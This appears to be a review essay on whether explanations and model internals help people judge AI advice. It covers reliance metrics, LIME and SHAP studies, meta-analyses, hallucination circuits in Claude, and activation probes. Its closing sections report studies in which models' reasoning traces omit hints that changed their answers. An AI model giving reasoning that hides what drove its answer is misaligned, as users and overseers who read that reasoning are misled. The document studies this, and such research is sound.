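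Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, give the general formula for a user who can't tell right answers from wrong ones:

expected accuracy = acceptance rate × model's accuracy + (1 − acceptance rate) × (1 − model's accuracy)

For a model that is right 80% of the time, this comes to 20% plus 0.6 times the acceptance rate. Her accuracy therefore rises steadily as she accepts more, reaching the model's 80% when she accepts everything. So when a model is usually right, persuasion alone can raise overall accuracy.

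*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which adding explanations in ordinary language raised "appropriate reliance", a score that combines accepting right advice and overriding wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the effect on acceptance did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, and the paper warns against reading the gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

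Persuasion can still leave users better off. In the example with 80 right answers, a user who accepted everything would judge 80 correctly, more than the 76 of the user with the informative justification. But counting correct judgements assumes that accepting a wrong answer is no worse than rejecting a right one. The persuasive justification stops the user from rejecting 16 right answers and leads her to accept 4 more wrong ones. If accepting a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a right one, she is worse off for having read it. In medicine, where a wrong answer may be a missed cancer, the ratio could easily be higher.

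### Sensitivity and bias

Discrimination in percentage points can change merely because a user becomes more willing to accept answers. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people pick out a signal from noise, separates how well she tells right answers from wrong ones from how willing she is to accept answers. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies it to advice from AI.

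The theory assumes that each answer leaves the user with an impression of how sound it is. Right answers tend to leave better impressions than wrong ones, but the two sets of impressions overlap, and each follows a bell curve of the same width. The user accepts an answer if her impression of it exceeds some threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. Bias, written c, is the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between them. The formulas are:

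d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of right answers she accepts, and F is the share of wrong answers she accepts. The function z turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of zero means she can't tell right answers from wrong ones at all. A negative c means she leans towards accepting.

In the example, the user who sees only the answers has a d′ of 0 and a c of −0.52. The persuasive justification leaves d′ at 0 and moves c to −1.28, while the informative one raises d′ to about 1.1.

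The user with the informative justification could also do better just by changing her threshold for accepting answers. Since the model is usually right, she should reject an answer only if it leaves a distinctly bad impression. With the best threshold and the same d′, she would accept about 97% of right answers and 76% of wrong ones, and judge about 82 out of 100 correctly, which is better than the model alone. Her discrimination would fall from 40 percentage points to about 20, even though her ability to tell right answers from wrong ones had not changed.

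The formulas don't work if someone accepts all or none of the wrong answers, because z is then infinite. This often happens when each participant sees only a few wrong answers. Researchers often correct for it by adding 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of answers before calculating each rate. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this correction to measure how well people can spot AI teammates.

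Low sensitivity and a poor threshold call for different remedies. Berger and colleagues reanalysed cases from ten datasets in which the AI's advice contradicted a person's own judgement. On average, people adopted the advice 34% of the time when it was right and 20% when it was wrong. They were poor at telling good advice from bad, and they were also too reluctant to take any. In one dataset, on detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was 87% accurate and people working alone were 51% accurate, so accepting more advice would have helped them. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates the same two problems by comparing each person with an ideal user who accepts the same share of the advice but chooses the best cases in which to accept it.

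### What the user would have decided alone

A user may accept a right answer because she already believed it, in which case the justification did nothing. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask participants to judge each case before they see the advice and again afterwards. They then calculate two measures:

relative AI reliance = times she switched to right advice ÷ times she was wrong at first and the advice was right

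relative self-reliance = times she kept her own judgement against wrong advice ÷ times she was right at first and the advice was wrong

Both measures leave out cases where her first judgement agreed with the advice, because nobody can tell whether the advice influenced her.

The two measures need to be read together, because a user who never changes her mind has a perfect relative self-reliance of 100% but a relative AI reliance of zero. Schemmer and colleagues tried out the measures on 199 people who had to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine. Among those who saw only the model's answer, relative self-reliance was 72% and relative AI reliance was 30%, which means they switched to wrong advice 28% of the time and to right advice 30% of the time. The researchers took the 72% as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice, but participants were reluctant to switch at all, and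 whether the advice was right made almost no difference.

Other participants also saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced the model. They switched to right advice 39% of the time and to wrong advice 31% of the time. The gap between these rates was about 8 percentage points, compared with about 1 without highlighting, which suggests that the highlighting was slightly informative. But each rate has a standard error of about 3 points, so the change in the gap could be due to chance.

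Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that people asked for a first judgement may cling to it, and that thinking about a case before seeing the AI's advice may itself reduce over-reliance. Schoeffer and colleagues note that many real decisions don't include an independent judgement before the advice arrives. Researchers can instead estimate what users would have decided from a separate group that works without AI, as Berger and colleagues did for some of their datasets. If 40% of the unaided group disagree with the model about a case, and only 30% of the advised group do, the advice changed the decisions of about a quarter of those who would have disagreed. This method avoids anchoring people to a first answer, but it can't show which individuals changed their minds.

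### Choices that decide what a study can show

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI when they should. It started with 729 search results and excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement with the AI or how often people switched, so the remaining studies should be among the more careful ones. Sixteen report the accuracy of final decisions. Thirteen report over-reliance but only eight report under-reliance, and a study that omits under-reliance can make a justification look useful when it only made people reject the AI's advice more often. Ten use relative AI reliance and nine use relative self-reliance. The review does not list sensitivity as a measure.

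Even measures with the same name can differ. Raees and Papangelis's formula for over-reliance divides the harmful switches by all cases where the user first disagreed with the AI, including those where the AI was right. With a more accurate model, fewer of these disagreements involve wrong advice, so over-reliance appears to fall even if users accept wrong answers as readily as before.

Whatever they measure, researchers studying justifications need a condition in which people see only the AI's answer. If they compare people who see an answer and a justification with people who have no AI at all, they can't separate the effect of the justification from the effect of the answer. It is also useful to include a condition with a meaningless explanation, such as the random highlighting in one of the hotel-review experiments in Berger and colleagues' reanalysis. If random highlighting raises acceptance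 as much as real highlighting does, the content of the highlighting can't be the cause.

Researchers also have to choose between using a model's natural errors and planting their own. Planting errors lets them show a right and a wrong answer to the same question, with justifications of similar length and style. But people may find invented errors easier or harder to spot than those a real model makes. This doubt applies to the seven of the 22 studies that used a simulated AI. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern that people might learn, from random ones, which people can't identify. A result for one kind may not hold for the other.

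The share of wrong answers also matters. Schemmer and colleagues' model was 86% accurate, but they chose the reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. If they had kept the natural rate, each participant would have seen only about two wrong answers among 16 reviews and would have judged about one of those reviews correctly before seeing the advice, which is far too few to measure one person's relative self-reliance. An even split also prevents persuasion alone from raising accuracy, as in the example with 50 right answers.

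In principle, researchers can measure acceptance rates with an even split of right and wrong answers, then calculate what those rates would mean for a model that is right 80% or 95% of the time. This assumes that people would treat the better model the same way, which is doubtful. Schoeffer and colleagues cite evidence that people rely too much on highly accurate systems and too little on weaker ones.

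Paying participants for correct decisions gives them a reason to look for errors. Schemmer and colleagues paid 12 cents for each correct decision on top of a fixed fee. Participants who earn the same whatever they decide may accept everything to finish sooner, and a helpful justification will then appear useless. But paying the same bonus for every correct decision penalizes both kinds of mistake equally, whereas in a hospital one kind can do more harm than the other.

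Whether participants can do the task alone affects what they can learn from a justification. Before seeing any advice, Schemmer and colleagues' participants were right about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People who know so little about a subject may be unable to spot flaws in a justification that an expert would notice, while people who already know the answers don't need the justification. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or online workers, and in about 45% the task had little to do with their expertise. Results from such studies may not apply to doctors or lawyers working in their own fields.

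Finally, researchers have to record what people do as well as how they feel about the system. Twenty of the 22 studies also collected self-reports, such as ratings of trust, confidence or usefulness, but these are a poor substitute for measuring behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their own reliance accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the AI's advice. Schemmer and colleagues' highlighting made participants more willing to switch to correct advice, but their average trust in the AI fell only from 4.45 to 4.40 on a seven-point scale.

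## Do explanations of how a model works help people decide when to rely on it?

Researchers have run dozens of experiments in which some people see only a model's answer and others also see an explanation of the model. Most use classifiers or other models that make only one kind of prediction, such as whether a review is positive or what an apartment will sell for. On average, explanations have helped people very little beyond the answer alone, and in some experiments they led people to accept more wrong answers. Researchers had hoped that explanations would help people notice when something irrelevant had driven a prediction, and reject it.

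### LIME, SHAP and heat maps

A modern classifier may combine millions of numbers to reach an answer, so seeing its calculations would be useless to most people. Explanation tools instead estimate how much each part of the input affected the output, often by changing the input and recording how the output changes.

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", approximates a classifier with a much simpler model that only has to be accurate for inputs close to the one being explained. Suppose a classifier rates a beer review as positive. LIME makes many copies of the review with different words deleted, runs the classifier on each copy and records the ratings. It then fits a formula that predicts each rating by adding up the weights of the words still present, and it counts the copies closest to the original most heavily. If ratings drop sharply whenever "refreshing" is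 missing, that word gets a large positive weight. LIME then highlights the words with the largest weights for the user. Because the formula adds up the words separately, it can't represent the way "not" reverses the meaning of "refreshing".

SHAP starts from the model's average prediction and divides the difference between that and the current prediction among the inputs. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its members. Suppose a model estimates the chance that someone earns more than $50,000 a year from two inputs, with these invented results:

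| What the model knows about the person | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% |
| Occupation only | 45% |
| Education only | 35% |
| Both | 75% |

If occupation is added first, it raises the prediction by 20 percentage points, and education then raises it by 30. In the other order, education adds 10 and occupation adds 40. SHAP averages over the two orders, so occupation gets 30 points and education gets 20, which add up to the full rise from 25% to 75%. Most models can't run with an input missing, so SHAP fills the gap with values taken from other people and averages the results. Eight inputs have 40,320 possible orders, so the software usually doesn't calculate every one.

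A heat map colours an image according to how much each region affected the model's output. The occlusion method makes one by covering the image one patch at a time and recording how far the model's score for its answer falls. Other methods, such as Grad-CAM, calculate the colours from the model's internal values. In either case, a bright patch over a mole shows that this region affected the output, but not whether the mole's colour, outline or size was responsible.

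LIME, SHAP and heat maps are all forms of feature attribution. They give no reason why an input should matter, so the user has to supply one.

### Confidence scores and SHAP charts

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested whether SHAP charts put people on their guard when a model is unsure, since no single input may stand out in the chart. They compared this with showing people how confident the model was. Participants read eight facts about a person from the 1994 US census, such as age and occupation, and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000. They then chose whether to keep their own prediction or use the model's, earning five cents for each correct decision and losing two for each wrong one. The researchers picked equal numbers of cases from each level of confidence, so that participants saw plenty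 of cases where the model was unsure. People working alone were right 65% of the time, and the model was right 75% of the time.

The experiment on confidence had 72 participants. Half of them saw a message showing how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. This group used the model's prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, while the other group used it about equally often at every confidence level. But the message didn't make people's final decisions more accurate. Cases where the model had low confidence were hard for people too, and their own predictions were less accurate than the model's even there, so those who doubted the model had no better prediction to use instead.

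The nine people who saw SHAP charts used the model's prediction about as often when its confidence was low as when it was high, much like people who saw only the prediction. Their accuracy was, if anything, slightly lower. Nine people are far too few to rule out a modest benefit from the charts, so this experiment is weak evidence about explanations, though it is good evidence about confidence scores.

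### Right and wrong advice alike

Several earlier studies had found that people made better decisions with explanations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in nearly all of these studies the AI was much more accurate than the people it advised. In one study, on fake hotel reviews, people with the AI's help were right 75% of the time, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. In such a study, explanations would have raised accuracy even if they only persuaded people to agree with the AI more often, and people would have done better still by always copying its answers.

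Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. More than 1,600 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was correct on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. One group saw the AI's answer and confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that LIME identified as favouring the AI's answer. Participants could earn a bonus for exceeding 90% accuracy on reviews, which they couldn't do by accepting every AI answer.

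On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. They reached 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, which was better than either people or the AI did alone, and 88% when evidence for the AI's answer was also highlighted. People who saw this highlighting did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. These effects were larger than the overall difference but roughly cancelled out. Highlighting evidence for both possible answers, or using phrases one of the researchers had picked by hand, also did not significantly improve accuracy over the confidence score.

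The same pattern appeared on the logic questions, where the "explanations" were short arguments for each answer, which a researcher had adapted or written. These arguments are justifications, so the problem isn't limited to feature attribution.

The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, people who saw highlighting did 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Most participants could have judged these reviews correctly without help, and they found out after each one whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people saw the AI make obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less.

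Few participants seem to have used the explanations to check the AI. In a sample of written comments that the researchers analysed, 138 people mentioned using the explanations, but only 17 described using them to check the AI's reasoning, while 29 said they used the highlighting to skim the text faster.

### A model with nothing hidden

Explanations can fail even when they are perfectly faithful to the model, unlike LIME's, which only approximate a classifier. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) found this in four experiments with 3,800 people, using a model simple enough to display in full. The model estimated the prices of New York apartments by adding fixed amounts, including $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Some participants saw these amounts and others saw only the estimate. The model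 used either two or eight facts about each apartment, but all participants saw the same apartments and could read all eight facts.

People who saw how the two-fact model worked were better at guessing its predictions. But they were no more inclined to follow it on ordinary apartments, where all the groups would have done better by copying its estimates than by adjusting them.

The researchers then showed participants a made-up apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model's estimate was far too high because it added the full $350,000 for every bathroom. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who could see the model's workings corrected this estimate less than those who couldn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment, with 750 other people and prices scaled down to typical American levels. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the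 two groups stayed about equally close to the model's estimate.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself, and their other two experiments suggest this too. When 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates for all the apartments before they saw the model, showing its workings no longer did any harm. Among 800 people who saw the model straight away, showing its workings did harm again, unless a message in red pointed out that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The participants were lay people working on a single task, so the effect may be smaller for an estate agent.

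### Later experiments

In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) tested feature attributions, examples of similar cases, and both together. Among 274 people, none of these improved any measure of reliance compared with advice given without an explanation. People who saw examples relied more on wrong advice, even though the examples seemed to make the model's predictions easier to interpret.

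Explanations can also raise people's confidence without improving their accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to choose the missing panel in visual pattern puzzles. People were right 37% of the time on their own, 50% after seeing the AI's answer, and 49% after also seeing an explanation, which was either an occlusion heat map or text from a language model. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale when they saw the explanation. In a second experiment, with 20 people in each group, heat maps again brought no significant gain over the answer alone.

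Explanations don't always create this false reassurance. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) found that AI advice made people slightly more confident, but found no sign that explanations raised their confidence further.

An explanation may even make people reject good advice. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment at a multinational fashion company, where staff decided how many products to send to each shop. When the staff felt very uncertain, they accepted fewer recommendations from a model they could interpret than from one they couldn't, and they performed worse, although the two models were about equally good. From interviews, the researchers concluded that some staff overruled the interpretable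 model because they overestimated their understanding of how it worked, which the researchers call "overconfident troubleshooting".

### What the pooled results compare

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies. To put different tasks on one scale, it divides the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. The result is called an effect size. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, an effect size of 0.5 means a gain of 10 points, and 0.1 means a gain of two.

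Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, combined results from nine articles. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, did the same with 27. Both looked at how accurately people classify things when they see an AI's answer with an explanation, and both made two comparisons. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals:

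| People with an answer and an explanation, compared with | Schemmer and colleagues | Haag |
|---|---|---|
| People working alone | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| People who see only the AI's answer | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

In Haag's analysis, people who saw an AI's answer with an explanation did substantially better than people working alone, but the answer could account for nearly all of that gain. That comparison included 4,589 participants. A second comparison, with 7,706 participants, isolated the effect of the explanation by using people who saw only the answer as the baseline, and the explanation added very little.

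Even that small benefit may be an overestimate. Haag graded each study by its risk of bias, for instance from unclear random assignment or selective reporting. Adding an explanation had an effect of 0.05 in the low-risk studies, which chance could easily produce, and 0.28 in the high-risk ones. Leaving out the high-risk studies reduced the overall effect from 0.09 to 0.07, which was no longer statistically significant. Haag also found no significant difference between the effects of feature attributions, examples and counterfactuals, which describe how the input would have to change for the model to give a different answer.

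Schemmer and colleagues counted confidence scores as explanations, while Haag grouped them with the answer-only conditions. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that this difference could matter, so it is reassuring that the two analyses' estimates are nearly the same.

Both analyses measured accuracy, not how well people could tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. An effect near zero could mean that people ignored the explanations, or that they accepted more right answers and more wrong ones, as they did with the beer reviews. A small positive effect could arise just because the explanations persuaded people to accept more answers, whether right or wrong.

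*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) sets a higher standard by comparing people using AI with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Across 370 results from 106 experiments, the combination did worse by an average of 0.23 standard deviations. It tended to beat both when people alone were better than the AI, and to fall short of the AI when the AI was better. Neither explanations nor confidence scores accounted for the differences in how well combinations did.

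In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images, using AI agents to find and read the studies. The new analysis drew on 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. Working with AI improved on working alone by more in the experiments where the AI gave an explanation. That result is exploratory, because it compares different experiments, and those with explanations may also have had better AI or more suitable tasks.

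A single experiment can produce all these findings. Suppose people alone are right 65% of the time, people with the AI's answer 74%, people with the answer and an explanation 75%, and the AI alone 80%. The explanation group is then 10 points better than people alone, one point better than people with only the answer, and five points worse than the AI. With a standard deviation of 20 points, these differences are effect sizes of 0.5, 0.05 and −0.25, close to the pooled figures. The explanation group does worse than the AI because people overrule its correct answers more often than they correct its wrong ones.

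### When people find out whether they were right

The most hopeful result comes from *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026), a re-analysis of the studies behind the 2024 review that was first posted in December 2025. Only 10 of the 74 studies included groups who received outcome feedback, meaning that they learned the correct answer after each case. A typical participant did about 30 cases in one session and never found out which decisions were right.

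People working with an AI did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone, by 0.31, when they had explanations but no feedback, and better by 0.30 when they had both explanations and feedback. The gap is large, but the positive figure is based on only 24 of the 370 results, and its plausible range runs from −0.18 to 0.48. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

None of the studies assigned people at random to receive feedback or not, so something else about those ten studies could explain the gap. Berger and colleagues adjusted for a dozen other features of the studies, one at a time, and the direction of the effect stayed the same. These checks make other explanations less likely, but they are weaker evidence than an experiment would provide.

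The result also leaves open how much the explanations contributed. Bansal and colleagues' participants received feedback after every decision, and those who saw explanations did better than either people or the AI alone. But those who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence outperformed both by about as much. An experiment like this can therefore show that people do well with explanations and feedback even when the explanations add nothing.

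### Knowing what ought to matter

The apartment with three bathrooms shows why a faithful explanation can fail to reveal an error. Suppose the average apartment has two bathrooms and 1,000 square feet, while this one has three bathrooms and 726 square feet. A SHAP chart would show the extra bathroom adding $350,000 to the estimate and the small size subtracting $274,000, which puts the estimate $76,000 above average. These figures correctly describe how the model reached its estimate. To see the mistake, a buyer has to know that a third bathroom adds much less than $350,000 to the value of a one-bedroom apartment. She also has to notice that this apartment has only one bedroom, which the chart leaves out because the model uses only bathrooms and size.

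The experiment's designers did predict the mistake. They saw from the model's workings that it overvalued extra bathrooms, and invented an apartment that would expose this. The information that hindered participants helped the designers because they were looking for a weakness and knew what a sensible price would depend on.

An explanation can also point to inputs that should matter even when the answer is wrong. One book review in Bansal and colleagues' study opened with praise but ended negatively, and the AI classed it as positive. Highlighting the praise makes that answer look reasonable, and a reader may not read to the end. The AI would also highlight praise in a positive review, so the highlighting doesn't help the reader tell a correct answer from a wrong one.

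Explanations are most useful when a person can't work out the answer alone but can still recognise a cue as irrelevant. Someone who knows exactly which inputs should matter, and by how much, can often work out the answer without the model. Zhang and colleagues cite a well-known image classifier for huskies that relied on snow in the picture. A person can see that snow is a bad reason without knowing anything about dogs. Bansal and colleagues mention a medical model that had learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors couldn't have calculated each patient's risk themselves, but they had good reason to doubt that rule once they saw it.

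In both examples, the explanation revealed a flaw in the model as a whole, which its developers could then fix. Judging a single answer is harder, because a classifier that relies on snow may still be right about the picture in front of the user. If huskies usually appear in snow in the pictures it classifies, a user who rejected every answer based on snow would reject mostly correct answers.

Users seem more likely to notice a bad cue when it appears plainly and when they are looking for one. In an experiment that Zhang and colleagues describe, people judged whether models were fair. Explanations that highlighted an unfair input in a particular decision alarmed them more than general descriptions of the model did, and better helped them tell fair models from unfair ones. But they were judging the models, not deciding whether to accept an answer. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' participants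 did have to make a decision, and showing them the price per bathroom made them worse at correcting the error until a message pointed out the apartment's odd layout.

Feedback might supply some of the knowledge that users lack. A person who learns the outcome of every case could discover that a model tends to be wrong when a certain input dominates its explanation, even without knowing beforehand that the input was a poor guide. Berger and colleagues caution that feedback works only if it is prompt and accurate, and if there is a pattern to find. A patient's outcome may not be known for years, and a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan.

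## What can a language model's internals reveal about a wrong answer?

Tools such as LIME study a model using only its inputs and outputs. With many language models, researchers can also read the activations, which are the numbers a model computes while producing an answer. Some researchers use activations to explain the model by describing how an answer arose, while others use them only to predict whether the answer is wrong. Such a prediction can be useful even if nobody understands the mechanism behind it.

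### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Lindsey and colleagues studied why Claude 3.5 Haiku invents facts about some people and not others, a failure researchers call hallucination. They asked it which sport Michael Batkin, a name it doesn't recognise, plays. Claude apologised and said it could find no record of him. But when they had the same model continue the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside the conversation format, it answered "pickleball".

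In a conversation, features that the researchers labelled "can't answer" are active by default and push the model towards an apology. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen these "can't answer" features. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features, which suppress the apology, and the model replies "basketball". To test this, the researchers switched on the "known answer" features during the Batkin question. Claude then named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

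The circuit fails when the model recognises a name but lacks the requested fact. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous paper that he didn't write. His name had activated some of the "known answer" features, though more weakly than Jordan's did. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, Claude declined to answer.

This explains a class of mistakes and gives users a reason to be wary of specific claims about well-known people. It doesn't show which claims are wrong, because the same features are active when Claude correctly says that Jordan played basketball. The account is also incomplete. Switching on the unfamiliar-name features did not make Claude refuse the Jordan question, and the researchers often had to change features far beyond their normal levels to see an effect. But it fits with *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024),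 which found similar signals and used them to make a model refuse questions about familiar people or invent details about unfamiliar ones.

### How a probe becomes a warning

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes.

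They first asked models for long answers full of specifics, on subjects such as biographies and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, then picked out each name, date or citation and labelled it as supported or not. This gave the researchers thousands of answers in which they knew, with some error, which details the model had made up. For each fragment of text, they recorded the activations at a layer near the end of the model. The simplest probe turns these into a probability:

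p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, and w is a list of weights, one for each activation. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1 with the function σ. Training adjusts the weights until invented details tend to score high and genuine ones low. Each detail's score is the highest score among its fragments, because in a phrase like "born in 2002" only the last digits may be wrong. A system can highlight every detail that scores above a chosen threshold.

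A low threshold catches more inventions but raises more false alarms. Researchers therefore often report the AUC (also written AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen wrong item scores higher than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, the simple probe had an AUC of 0.87. A version that also makes small adjustments to the model reached 0.90. Methods that measure how uncertain the model is about its words reached only 0.71.

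With the threshold set so that 10% of genuine details were wrongly flagged, the stronger version of the probe caught 72% of the invented ones. The share of warnings that are correct depends on how often the model invents details. If 200 of 1,000 details are invented, the probe flags 144 of them along with 80 genuine details, so 64% of its warnings are correct. If only 50 are invented, it flags 36 of them and 95 genuine details, and the share falls to about 27%.

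Obeso and colleagues also tried using a probe to stop the model from answering. On a set of hard factual questions, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stopping it whenever a probe score crossed the threshold made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing errors meaningfully also blocked about half of the correct answers. The researchers consider the probes too unreliable for real products.

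Some of the measured errors may come from the labels. On Wikipedia passages with planted mistakes, the labelling procedure found 81% of the mistakes and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. The probes also target invented things, so they may miss a false connection between real ones, such as when Claude wrongly credited a real paper to Karpathy.

### New kinds of question

A probe is useful to the public only if it works on questions unlike those in its training data. Obeso and colleagues' stronger probe reached an AUC of 0.91 on medical questions and 0.88 on mathematics problems, although they had trained it on neither. Training on short trivia answers transferred less well, lowering AUC by about 0.10 on long answers.

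Many other detectors have done worse outside the tests on which they first scored well. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) evaluated 22 detection methods on six datasets. Four of the datasets include both a right and a wrong answer in the prompt, so a detector can succeed by picking up differences in wording. On one of these, a simple comparison of words scored 0.98 without using any model's internals. On a dataset where models wrote their answers freely, two kinds of trained probe still did well, averaging 0.88 across twelve models. On another, RAGTruth, which tests whether answers stick to supplied documents, all the methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57, about as well as guessing.

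Detecting unsupported answers in RAGTruth may still be possible. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports doing so by having a second model read the answers and probing that model instead. But its default warning threshold was imperfect on RAGTruth and further off on other data, so anyone using the probe elsewhere would have to reset it. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) found a more drastic failure, in which a signal's score fell from 0.943 on ready-made pairs of right and wrong answers to 0.477 on text that the model had generated itself.

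### What the probe is detecting

Probes may fail in these ways because they detect something that usually accompanies a wrong answer rather than wrongness itself. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this with sentences for a model to complete, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". "Obama" and "Chicago" may appear together so often in a model's training data that it answers "Chicago", when the right answer is Honolulu. The researchers separated such mistakes from guesses by blocking the influence of the person's name. If the model's prediction then changed more than it did for a typical correct answer, they attributed the mistake to a strong but false association.

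For Llama-3-8B, detection methods caught the guesses well, with AUCs of 0.86 to 0.93, but scored only 0.48 to 0.69 on false associations. Inside the model, recalling a false association looked much like recalling a fact. False associations made up about 16% of the model's wrong answers overall, but about 29% on the subjects with the most Wikipedia readers. As with Karpathy's paper, the problem is worst on subjects the model has plenty of material about.

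Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested whether a probe tracks the truth of an answer or the model's own verdict on it. After each answer, Lu asked the model whether it believed the answer was correct, then selected the cases where it confidently rejected a right answer or endorsed a wrong one. A probe that tracked truth would score the rejected right answers higher. Lu built each probe from right and wrong answers in one subject, either mathematics or films, and tested it on the other. In all eight tests, across four models, the probe scored the endorsed wrong answers higher. Because Lu selected for these conflicts, the study can't show how common they are, but it suggests that a probe will tend to miss confident mistakes, which users are least likely to suspect.

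Probes may not depend much on how the answer arose. Obeso and colleagues' probes lost only about 0.02 to 0.04 in AUC when applied to text that a different model had written. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that activations could predict a correct answer before the model had stated one, with an AUC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for simple features of the text so far. But the activations did not beat a language model trained to judge the visible text. So a working probe isn't necessarily evidence that the model has information missing from the visible text.

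Detecting a mistake in the reasoning does not always mean that the answer is wrong. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a probe detected errors with an AUC above 0.98 when they were planted in the material that five models were reasoning from, but its score did not predict whether the error would reach the final answer.

### Asking the model

Most users can't read activations, but they can ask the model whether its answer is right. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports that a model, when asked to verify its own answers, approved at least 97% of the right ones and 59% of the wrong ones. In signal detection terms, its sensitivity (d′) was 1.78 and its bias (c) was −1.14, which means it distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well but was strongly biased towards approving its own. It approved only 31% of plausible wrong answers that came from elsewhere.

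Users can also ask why the model gave its answer, or read its reasoning trace. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts how researchers came to distrust these accounts. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to prompts, such as a suggested answer or worked examples whose correct answers followed a positional pattern. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models' written reasoning did not mention them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and counted how often reasoning models' traces mentioned using them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces did so in 25% of the cases where a hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a long trace is not evidence that the model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

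Young repeated the experiment with twelve open models and 498 questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong option. In one hint, for example, a Stanford professor favoured the option, and in another it appeared in a fake answer key. Young counted a hint as influential if adding it changed a model's answer to the hinted option, which happened 10,276 times. The traces acknowledged relying on the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%.

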